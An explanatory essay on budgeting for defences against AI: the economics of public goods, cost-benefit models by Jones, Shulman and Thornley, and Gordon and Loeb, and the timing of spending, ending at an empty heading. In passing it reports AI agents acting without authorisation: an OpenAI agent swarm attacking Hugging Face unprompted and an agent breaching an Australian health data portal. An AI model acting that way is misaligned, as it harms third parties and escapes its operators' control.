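# How governments should fund defences against a technology they cannot halt

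## What it means that a technology cannot be halted

Governments sometimes have to pay for protection against a technology that will keep improving whatever they decide. Air ministries faced this problem with the long-range bomber, hospitals and banks face it with malicious software, and finance ministries began to face it with artificial intelligence (AI) in the 2020s. The subject falls between defence economics and ordinary public budgeting. Officials have to decide how much to spend, when and on what, while others determine how fast the threat develops and a single breakthrough abroad may make last year's purchase useless.

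Suppose a finance ministry in a middle-sized country is asked to fund the protection of hospitals and power companies against attacks by AI systems. No company in the country builds the most advanced systems. The official who reads the request does not know when the next advanced system will arrive, and her minister has no say in the timing. Whoever wrote the request probably assumed that the state should pay rather than the hospitals, and that nobody can stop the technology. The official should check both assumptions before deciding how much, if anything, to pay.

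### Why the state pays

A public good is something one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can exclude those who did not pay. National defence is the textbook case, and a public warning about a flaw in widely used software comes close. Suppose it costs $10 million a year to find and publish such flaws, and the warnings are worth $1 million a year to each of 40 hospitals, or $40 million in total. No single hospital will spend $10 million to get $1 million, and each does best if the others pay. Paul Samuelson's 1954 rule is to add up what one more unit of the good is worth to everybody who benefits, and to keep buying until that sum no longer exceeds the cost of the unit. A body that can tax all 40 hospitals has some chance of funding the warnings up to that level.

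The state also pays because an accident can harm third parties. A company that builds a dangerous system counts only its own losses, which may be a small part of the total. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He runs the AI company Anthropic and is not a neutral source, but the same reasoning applies to smaller sums. A company can lose no more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. It does, however, bear the cost of being careful. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and spoke of a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence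 Control Question* (2026).

Making the companies pay through the courts seems vital but not enough on its own, as Mowshowitz (2026) says of liability in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A lawsuit needs a defendant the court can reach, and it cannot reach a foreign army or an anonymous gang. The case for public money is therefore strongest where the attacker is out of reach and the benefit spreads widely. It is much weaker for a hospital's own passwords and backups, which mostly protect that hospital.

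### Three situations and four questions

For budgeting purposes, a government cannot halt a technology if nothing it could do during the budget period, alone or through realistic agreements, would keep the dangerous capability from everyone who might use it against the country or release it by accident. Whether a technology meets this definition depends on the government, the period and the level of capability. The definition does not specify how quickly the capability will spread, which can greatly affect how much money is needed.

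People say a technology "cannot be halted" in three different situations. In the first, no government could stop it because the knowledge and equipment have already spread. An AI model with published weights (the file of numbers that makes it work) is in this situation once thousands of people have copied the file. Spending on restraint would achieve nothing against that model, so the whole budget should go to protection.

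Sometimes a government could stop its own firms but not those in other countries. Restraint at home then removes only the danger that comes from home. That could be most of the danger if the worry is an accident in a domestic laboratory, or almost none of it if the worry is a foreign intelligence service.

Governments acting together could slow some technologies, by treaty or by controls on a scarce input, but not stop them. An official can then spend money on delay as well as on protection, and has to work out how much a month of delay is worth.

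A government can better judge which situation its country is in by asking who has the technology, whether outsiders can see it spread, whether rivals would keep an agreement, and whether halting it at home would make the country safer.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray propellants that destroy the ozone layer, are an example of a technology governments could halt. A modest number of chemical companies made them, and air samples could reveal violations. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one of the gases, CFC-11, had been rising for several years despite the ban. Others traced much of the rise to eastern China, and the emissions then fell again. Rival countries had reasons to comply, since substitutes existed and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted trade with countries that stayed out. A country that stopped on its own also reduced the damage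 slightly from the first day, because the damage depends on total world emissions. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, nine years before the treaty. A ministry that assumed in 1990 that nobody could stop the industry, and set money aside for decades of unchecked ozone loss, would have wasted much of that money.

Nuclear weapons are a different case. Nine states have them, and outsiders can usually see the technology spread, if sometimes years late, because reactors and enrichment plants are large and test explosions shake the ground. Most states joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and kept to it, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s. The weapons have spread much more slowly than that, though it is hard to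 say how much of this is due to the treaty. A state that gives up its own weapons does little to reduce its exposure to those of others. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, but this removed none of the missiles that other states could have aimed at it. Governments have paid for both inspection and protection, and some of the protection sped up the arms race.

### AI at the end of 2026

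People disagree about whether AI can be halted. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter, appeared in July 2026, and Amodei took up the phrase in September. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He wanted outside evaluators inside every leading company, then common limits among companies in democracies, then as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible. He said this did not mean halting training or technical progress.

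Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The governments were less receptive. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by the commentator Alberto, gives President Trump's reply as "whoever wins AI wins" and quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times calling the plan an attempt to curb China's AI. Trump opposed new rules that might slow development but said that the authorities could step in when needed, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026).

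Later in September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). By 11 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, was saying that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A warning channel is useful but does not limit what anyone builds.

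On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a law to slow it down. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself would delay the start of pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Also on 30 November, OpenAI called for limits on how far AI may outstrip people.

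Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He wants a deal because he thinks safety needs many years of slowdown and the American lead over China is nowhere near that long. He would resume development only if the talks failed and China seemed set on racing, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland and Amodei are still fairly close on the point that matters to a budget, since neither expects one government acting alone to halt AI for long. They differ mainly on whether the two governments could agree, and on how many years of work are needed to get from today's methods to a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people).

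The four questions have mixed answers here. Few players are at the very front, where Alberto thinks two American companies dominate. But Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

AI development is hard to observe from outside, much harder than CFCs were. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the delayed training run and nobody outside will see the day it starts. This point doesn't depend on the post's cynicism about motives. Even as a developer, OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals keep to comparable standards. Evaluators embedded in the companies might fix part of this if they are allowed to report what they find.

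On compliance, McGuire told a panel that the thin results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can bear. Whether a domestic halt helps also depends on which country imposes it. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, VOA reports. The US government could in principle have stopped OpenAI, but the Australian government could not.

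The United States and China could probably slow AI together, and each could stop its own firms. An official in a middle-sized country has to treat the pace of AI development as fixed, while hoping that those two countries change it.

### Choosing the date

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), instead treats the launch date as a choice and asks which date would give people now alive the longest and best lives. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because it would cure ageing. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives a longer expected life than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or when x is below about 97%.

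*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then lets safety work reduce the risk over time, which can make waiting worthwhile. In its table of best delays, a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year gives a wait of about eight months, and a starting risk of 50% that falls at the same rate gives one of over nine years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, however, launching immediately is best in the model at either starting level, because people would go on dying while the risk barely fell.

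These results count only existing people. Somebody who gives weight to future generations would accept far less risk, but Bostrom leaves that analysis for later. He also concedes that "Nobody has full control over AGI timelines" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at all tasks). He divides the delay into two parts. The first is the time until AGI is technically possible, which depends mostly on competition and technical difficulty. The second is a pause between that point and full deployment. Company leaders or policymakers might be able to choose the pause, but most finance ministries control neither part.

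Two points in Bostrom's paper are still useful to governments that cannot halt the technology. First, a pause is valuable only for the work people do during it, so to the extent that money speeds up safety work, the case for a pause is also a case for funding that work. Second, Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks and months after researchers have the finished system. If he is right, testing teams need funding before the system is finished, since nobody can hire and train them in a few weeks. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous places, or a pause might come too early and leave people unwilling to try again when it would help.

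### What a few months are worth

Valuing delay requires three terms. Suppose a family's house loses power in winter storms. Buying a generator in July is front-loaded spending, because most of the money goes out before the threat has appeared in force. Buying one after the first long blackout is reactive spending. The family could also pay an electrician a few hundred dollars in July to fit the socket and switch that a generator requires, and leave the generator itself for later. This is a hedge, a small early payment that makes a large later purchase faster or cheaper. Part of its value is that it keeps the larger decision open.

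Lead time runs from the decision to fund a defence to the day it works, say six weeks for the generator, or one week if the socket is already there. Warning time runs from clear evidence of the threat to the first serious harm, which for the family is the three days between the forecast and the outage. Service life is how long the defence works before it wears out or becomes obsolete. The generator might last fifteen years, or three if the family changes to electric heating that it is too small to run. Reactive spending arrives in time only if the lead time is no longer than the warning time. If the family waits for the forecast, the generator will be more than five weeks late, or four days late if the socket is already there.

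Lifland used his group's model to estimate how much time slowing AI could add, though the uncertainty is wide. Amodei's proposed law would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve later ones. If that rule applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day version, if kept up throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. The late start to pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the research would continue, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat underestimates this delay.

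These numbers are small compared with the lead time of most public projects. Suppose the ministry needs 18 months to fit new defences in its hospitals and expects 12 months of warning, which leaves it six months short. If slowing AI adds two months of warning, the ministry is still four months short and must begin before it has the evidence. If it had been only one month short, the same delay would have let it wait for the evidence.

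The effect of a delay also depends on when it happens. If companies hold a model back after it has shown a dangerous capability, the harm comes later but the evidence does not, so governments have more warning and reactive spending is more likely to work. A waiting period that starts when a model is finished can have this effect. If companies instead start a training run late, the evidence and the harm are delayed by about the same amount, so the warning time stays the same and the delay helps only a ministry that has already begun to spend.

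Slower progress can also lengthen the service life of a defence. For example, if a filter costs $12 million and works until the next generation of models arrives, protection costs $2 million a month when generations come every six months, but $1.5 million a month when they come every eight.

Officials cannot safely count on any of these months yet. Anthropic can end its voluntary commitments whenever it likes, and nobody outside the company can check the dates. A cautious official would therefore plan the hospital defences as if there were no delay, and move the dates only once a delay is legally binding and outsiders can verify it. Verification also costs money. Paul Triolo, a China and technology analyst, told VOA that both governments would need domestic systems that oblige companies to report serious incidents, and probably technical staff dedicated to the warning channel. For a country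 that can influence the pace at all, those salaries belong in the same defence budget as the hospital filters.

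## Setting the size of the budget

Once a government has decided to pay for some protection, it must decide how much to spend. In principle, cost-benefit analysis can settle this: the government increases the budget as long as the next dollar prevents at least a dollar's worth of harm. This requires a monetary value for harm, including deaths, and an estimate of how much harm each dollar prevents. Governments have long experience setting monetary values for harm, but nobody has measured how much harm a dollar of AI safety spending prevents, and much of the disagreement about the size of the budget stems from this.

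Economists put a price on preventing a death, which they call the value of a statistical life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would save one of them on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. US agencies use roughly this figure when they write safety and pollution rules.

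### Jones's model

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applied this price to the chance that AI kills everyone. Charles Jones is an economist at Stanford, and he assumes that people will develop AI regardless. His model has one typical person with an income y, who spends x on reducing the risk (mitigation) and consumes the rest, c. At the end of a period of about ten years AI causes extinction with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Otherwise the person lives on and enjoys a future worth V. She chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

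u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the satisfaction she gets from consumption now, and β discounts the future slightly. Each dollar of mitigation costs her some consumption and makes it a little more likely that she will get V. She should stop when the loss from the last dollar equals the gain. If s is the share of income that goes to mitigation, this condition becomes:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

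In Jones's formula, spending on mitigation relative to consumption equals effectiveness × risk × the value of life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when everyone spends 1% more on mitigation, and risk is the chance of extinction. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Average US consumption was about $56,000 a person in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of it. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, both of which Jones considers low, the result is 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

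For fuller results he needs a curve that relates spending to risk. He assumes that spending can't remove all of the risk, and that each extra dollar removes less than the one before. In the baseline case, he gives no weight to future generations and assumes that the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

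With these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if the person also cares about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2% and the other main inputs from similarly wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of them and zero in 33.1%.

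Zero is the right answer when even the first dollar costs more than it is worth. Jones gives an approximate test, which is to spend nothing if

ξ × T × WTP < 1

In this test, ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, and T is the number of years before the danger arrives. WTP, or willingness to pay, is the most that people would give to eliminate all the removable risk, as a fraction of a year's GDP. A typical 40-year-old will have 30 years left to live when the danger arrives, so her life will then be worth about 120 years of consumption after discounting. Removing half of a 1% risk of losing it is worth 120 × 1% × 0.5 = 0.6, or 60% of a year's GDP. The baseline product is therefore 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If spending is five times less effective, ξ is 0.1 and the product is 0.6, which is below 1, so the country should spend nothing.

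### A problem with the units

Spending 15.8% of GDP a year does not fit the value of life that Jones starts from. Over ten years it comes to 158% of a year's GDP, or about $134,000 a person at the $85,000 he uses for US GDP per head. That spending cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 a person at $10 million a life. People would be paying four times what the protection is worth to them, which can't be the best choice in a model based on comparing costs with benefits.

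The cause seems to be that the model measures the value of life in years of income but counts the consumption lost to ten years of spending only once. Measured against ten years of income, the 120 becomes 12 and the willingness to pay becomes 0.06. The baseline test then gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.06 = 0.3, and the best spending at a 1% risk is zero. The equation depends only on the product of the risk and the value of life, so 15.8% is the answer for a 10% risk and 8.3% for a 5% risk. The simulations have the same problem, so with consistent units many more than a third of them would give zero.

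The rough calculation is easier to correct. An effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth $10 million give $1,000 a person for the whole period. Spread over ten years, that is $100 a person a year. The total is a little over 0.1% of US GDP, but still about $34 billion a year.

Jones has kept to the larger numbers. Gilson (2026), who interviewed him for Stanford's business school, reports that he thinks the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. Jones also said he could not give the exact figure, only that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That weaker claim could well be right, even though the percentages are too unreliable to use in a budget request.

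### How much the answer depends on guesses

With consistent units, the model's recommended spending is zero at a risk of 1% and a sixth of the economy at a risk of 10%. Experts' estimates of the risk span a wider range than that. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, doubts that such answers are good enough, because overconfidence, framing and the ease of recalling vivid examples may bias them. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who complained that many of the survey's questions took an existential-risk perspective and said he wanted a careful risk analysis instead.

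Without the survey, the official would have a wide range of probabilities and no good way to choose one, which would not justify assuming the risk is zero. Lashkari mentions one response, ambiguity aversion, which is to pick the budget that does best under the worst plausible probability. This tends to favour more protection if the doubt is about how large the danger is. If the doubt is about whether the spending works, the same rule leads to not spending, because in the worst plausible case the spending does nothing.

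Effectiveness is the weaker input, because Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk does not come from any experiment or past programme. His simulations show how the result changes with this assumption, but they average over 10 million guesses, not measurements. Lashkari also doubts that one can treat mitigation as a separate purchase, because most proposals for reducing the risk would change how companies develop AI. If the best protection is to hold back a model for six months, most of the cost is lost income from AI, and very little of it would appear in a safety budget.

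Jones's comparison with Covid-19 has the same difficulty. He notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, and that many experts think the danger from AI is at least as large. But the 4% was mostly lost economic activity, and no legislature voted to spend that amount. Jones himself says there is little sense that 4% was the best amount.

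### Starting from a list of projects

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley build a total by listing things the US government could buy, adding up the prices and asking whether the whole list is worth it. The list includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, measures against nuclear war and research on AI safety. They expect all of it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years.

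Shulman and Thornley assume that the list would lower the chance of a global catastrophe, meaning one that kills at least 5 billion people, by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Since the world has fewer than 9 billion people, an average American's chance of dying falls by at least 5/9 of that, or about 0.055 points. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They then suppose that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. At a 7% discount rate, the benefit falls to $646 billion, still well above $400 billion.

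About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. The list therefore passes a cost-benefit test without any weight on future generations, so the case for it does not depend on longtermism, the best-known argument for spending on these risks. Longtermists say extinction would be an overwhelming moral loss because so many future people would never live. Shulman and Thornley think this argument goes too far for a democratic government, because it would justify extreme sacrifices now, such as cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, in return for tiny reductions in risk. Voters would reject that, but they already accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for roads and clean air. Some people take a position between the two, thinking extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths but still refusing such sacrifices. A budget official can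 make the case for the spending without settling how much weight future generations deserve.

The weak point is again effectiveness. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to agree that the list would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and themselves expect 0.5 points. On their conservative assumptions, the list breaks even at about 0.06 points, which leaves some room for error but not much.

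A good result for the whole list does not mean that every item is worth buying. About $300 billion of the projected cost is for defence against pandemics, and up to $10 billion over the decade is for AI safety and governance. By the same arithmetic, $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. The paper uses an estimate that puts the risk from AI at 10% over a century, or roughly 1% per decade, so the AI spending has to remove only about 0.15% of that risk. It is hard to be confident that a research programme would achieve less than that, though it could if companies ignored the results.

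Jones expects spending to achieve far less than Shulman and Thornley do. The $400 billion is about 1.3% of a year's US GDP, and on Jones's baseline curve it would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume a reduction more than twenty times as large. Their list covers three kinds of catastrophe while Jones covers one, which explains some of the gap. The rest is probably because they picked particular projects that looked cheap for what they do, while Jones uses one smooth curve for all spending up to a year's GDP and beyond. The first few billion dollars may be far more productive than his curve implies, and the last trillion far less. An official asking for a small budget should therefore give more weight to the list.

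### Who gets the benefit

*Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly, but doubts that governments will. Chevalier tests this doubt against spending on asteroids, which could also destroy a city or kill everyone. By her estimate, the United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024, including a 2022 mission that changed an asteroid's path. She guesses that this work halved a risk to the country of 2.4 in a million per year, which saves about 4,100 American lives on average over ten years. Even if the work cost $3 billion in total, that is about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

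Public opposition is an unlikely reason for low spending on asteroid defence, since only 9% of Americans in a 2023 Pew survey thought NASA should not be doing it. Chevalier considers several other explanations. People may not regard extinction as equal to the sum of all the individual deaths, or may struggle to judge very small probabilities. Countries may also rely on each other to pay, because deflecting an asteroid protects everyone, whereas staying at home during the pandemic mostly protected the person who did so. She estimates that Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and nobody else spends a meaningful amount.

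A middle-sized country receives only a small share of the benefit from research that makes the whole world safer. Suppose it has 50 million people, values a life at $5 million, and could fund research that lowers the world's risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. That would save 500 of its own people on average, worth $2.5 billion, and about 80,000 people in a world of 8 billion. If the research costs $4 billion, the country should not pay for it alone, but two such countries should pay for it together. Samuelson's rule of adding up everyone's benefit still applies, but no government can tax the whole world. Filters in the country's own hospitals avoid this problem because most of the benefit stays at home. The country can therefore justify a large budget for local protection by its own costs and benefits, while the amount it should contribute to shared safety research depends on who else contributes.

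### Several catastrophes at once

Other departments will have their own dangers to report. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that a government cannot judge large programmes one at a time. In its simplest example, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each would halve consumption. People would give up 40% of their consumption, now and later, to avert either one alone. To avert both, they would give up 60% rather than 80%, because someone who has already given up 40% feels any further loss much more.

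Now suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption. Each project is worth funding on its own, since 40% is more than 35%. But after paying for the first, people would give up only a third of their remaining consumption to avert the second, which would cost 35% of it. The best policy is to avert only one. In another of their examples, with three catastrophes, the government should avert the two smaller ones and leave the largest, even though it should choose the largest if it could avert only one.

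Martin and Pindyck also tried the method on seven real dangers, using numbers they call speculative. The amounts people would pay to avert each danger on its own add up to about 46% of consumption, but they would pay only 34% to avert all seven together. Which dangers the government should avert depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. At a moderate rate, it should avert all except a climate catastrophe and earthquakes. At a higher rate, it should avert a climate catastrophe too, but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes.

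None of this makes a practical difference for a $50 million hospital programme, where ordinary cost-benefit analysis works, but it would matter at the scale of Jones's percentages. A finance minister would be making this mistake if they approved 8% of GDP for AI, and then similar sums for pandemics and the climate, because each had passed its own test. Martin and Pindyck warn that many small programmes can add up to the same problem.

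One policy can protect against several dangers. Offline backups, for example, protect a hospital from AI agents, ordinary criminals and floods in the server room. If three departments each assess the backups only against the danger they are responsible for, all three may reject them even though the combined benefit is well above the cost. The finance ministry should add up the benefits across all the dangers and fund the backups once.

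### A ceiling from computer security

Most of what a ministry protects against is much smaller than extinction, and here security economics has a well-known rule. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published it in 2002 for companies protecting their data. Let v be the chance of a breach and L the loss if one happens, so that the expected loss is v × L. Spending z on security lowers the chance of a breach to S(z, v). The company wants to make its net benefit as large as possible:

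(v − S(z, v)) × L − z

Gordon and Loeb found that, for two broad families of curves, the best z is never more than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37%. Suppose, for example, that the chance of a breach falls exponentially as spending rises, and the first dollar prevents m dollars of expected loss. The best z is then (ln m)/m of the expected loss. If the first dollar prevents $10 of loss, this is 23%. If it prevents $100, it is only 5%, because a small amount of spending prevents most of the loss. The fraction peaks at 37% when m is about 2.7, and when m is below 1 the company should spend nothing.

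Jones's curve is also exponential, so the rule can be used to check his result. People in his baseline would pay 60% of a year's GDP to eliminate the removable risk, so they should spend at most 22% of a year's GDP in total. Over ten years, that is 2.2% a year rather than 15.8%.

The 37% is a ceiling, and the right amount is often far below it. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2016) uses the example of an invented appliance maker that adds security to each of its databases in steps of $1 million. A database with $100 million at stake and a 60% chance of a breach has an expected loss of $60 million, and the company should spend $4 million on protecting it. It should spend less on an equally valuable database with an 80% chance of a breach, because money doesn't always do the most good on the most exposed targets.

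The rule assumes that each dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before, and that no amount of money removes the risk completely. Later mathematicians extended the result to many other curves relating spending to risk. But Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found curves that meet the original assumptions and still justify spending close to 50% of the expected loss. After relaxing one technical condition, he got close to 100%. His examples start from defences that can remove the risk completely for a fixed sum. Suppose the expected loss is $8 million, complete protection also costs $8 million, and the remaining risk is proportional to the square of the share of that sum left unspent. The best amount to spend is $4 million, half the expected loss, which leaves a quarter of the risk. Kjell Hausken had earlier exceeded the rule's limit with curves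 on which the first dollars do little and later ones do more. A filter that is useless until every hospital on a shared network has it would follow such a curve.

Willemson points out that the model also omits any effect of security spending on the attacker's costs. It takes v and L as given, so an official facing AI systems that improve every few months has to re-estimate both each time the systems improve.

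When a single company applies the rule, it counts only its own losses. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou describe an extension that includes the harm to everyone else. Suppose an attack would cost a hospital $20 million and has a 40% chance of happening. The expected loss is $8 million, and the ceiling on spending is about $2.9 million. If the attack would also cost patients and neighbouring hospitals $30 million, the expected loss is $20 million and the ceiling rises to about $7.4 million. A government that wants the hospital to account for the extra loss has to pay for the added protection or require it.

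### What the money can buy

Willingness to pay measures only demand, as Martin and Pindyck stress. A workable budget also depends on which defences suppliers can provide, at what price and how soon.

In slides from August 2025, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion on AI, a third of 1% of US GDP, but Shulman and Thornley's projects for AI safety and governance come to about $1 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley did not claim that this was all the field could use, and Jones did not say what the remaining $99 billion would fund. None of them estimated how quickly the field could grow.

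Suppose the middle-sized country has 200 engineers who can secure hospital networks, and each costs $300,000 a year with equipment, so together they can do $60 million of work a year. If the ministry gets $600 million, it may bid up the pay of the same 200 people or hire firms that have never secured a hospital. Either way, the risk falls little more than it would have with $60 million. In the models, spending becomes much less effective once the trained people are all employed, so the government should account for the supply of engineers from the start when it calculates the total.

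An official can combine the methods. She estimates the expected loss to everyone in the country, takes about 37% of it as a first ceiling, and checks whether her defences are exceptions to that rule. She then prices specific projects, drops any that would cost more than the harm they prevent, and asks the people who would do the work how much of it they could finish in a year. If the expected loss is $500 million, the ceiling is about $185 million. If the worthwhile projects come to $150 million but the engineers can do only $60 million of work this year, she might ask for $60 million, plus $10 million to train more engineers if they would finish training before the threat arrives.

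## Spending before the threat arrives or waiting

The official who asked for $60 million of engineers' work and $10 million of training has no timetable for spending it. She could spend most of the money now or wait until she knows more. The arguments for spending early and for waiting each depend on several premises, which may be true of some defences in her budget and false of others.

### The case for spending early

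People who want to spend early usually argue first that some defences take longer to prepare than any likely warning would allow. A hospital can order equipment in a week but may need two years to find and train the people who run it.

One objection is that governments can shorten lead times when they have to. They can suspend tendering rules, pay overtime and borrow staff. Companies had Covid-19 vaccines ready within a year of the virus first being sequenced, whereas most earlier vaccines had taken many years. But those companies drew on long research into coronaviruses and messenger RNA, so late spending only partly explains their speed.

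Some work also has to happen in order. Engineers can't choose a filter before somebody has listed the hospital's systems, and can't train staff on it before they have tested it. Four such steps of six months each take two years. Tripling the budget may shorten each step, but the steps still can't run side by side. The philosopher Toby Ord called this "serial depth" in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a British research group. He gave it as a reason to start research early, though he was least sure of this reason. The examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most, which would justify starting two years before the danger but not twenty.

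In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how hard it is to catch up on AI safety research after a slow start. He takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project. In his scenario, AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at nearly every mental task in 18 months. To keep the danger from the last model below a ceiling of roughly 1% a month, safety researchers must halve it almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months even with all of a company's computing power, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. A company can't make up for a slow start by giving safety researchers all its computing power at the end, because raising their share from the usual 5% to 100% makes them learn only 2.74 times as fast. These figures come from putting one group's judgments into a model, and Gan says nobody has measured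 how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

Research done early also protects people for longer. In the same model, an extra month's worth of research removes about m × A of danger, where A is the total danger still to come and m is the fraction of it that the research removes. Gan is valuing a pause in development, so he also subtracts the danger of running the current model for another month, but a government that can't order a pause can leave out that subtraction. At the start, m is 8.6% and A is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. An extra month's worth of research then lowers that chance to about 72%. Once half the danger has passed, a month's worth of research removes only half as much, unless the researchers have become twice as productive.

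For this reason, and because customers value computing power more as models improve, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) concludes that safety research should get its largest share of computing power, relative to customers, early on. In the paper's baseline, customers give up 11.5% of their services over the 18 months to allow extra safety research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. The case for doing more safety research early is weaker if the findings stop applying to later models, and it can fail if safety research quickly becomes more productive, as it might if AI did much of it.

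Irreversible harm is another reason to spend early. A hospital can restore a deleted database from a copy, but it can't make stolen patient records secret again or bring back a patient who died while the emergency department was closed. However, most attacks on a hospital do repairable damage, and staff learn what to buy from frequent small attacks. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to spend early only on defences against permanent losses.

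People who favour early spending also doubt that there will be enough warning. In his 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord writes that "we can't just wait until the uncertainty is resolved", because he expects the uncertainty to last until the events are upon us and only crude responses are left. He illustrates it with the estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for predicting early dates. They imply a 28% chance that AI transforms the world during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. Ord compares a minister who picks a convenient date from such a range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

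Ord is writing about the date of one enormous change, whereas a ministry that guards against ordinary break-ins may well get useful warnings, for instance when attackers use the same tools on hospitals abroad. And if the official can't see what is coming, she also can't tell which defence to buy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe, but adds that precautions rest on limited evidence and so are more likely to backfire. It deliberately leaves some risks for later, because a defence is much easier to design once people know how the dangerous capability arises.

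### The case for waiting

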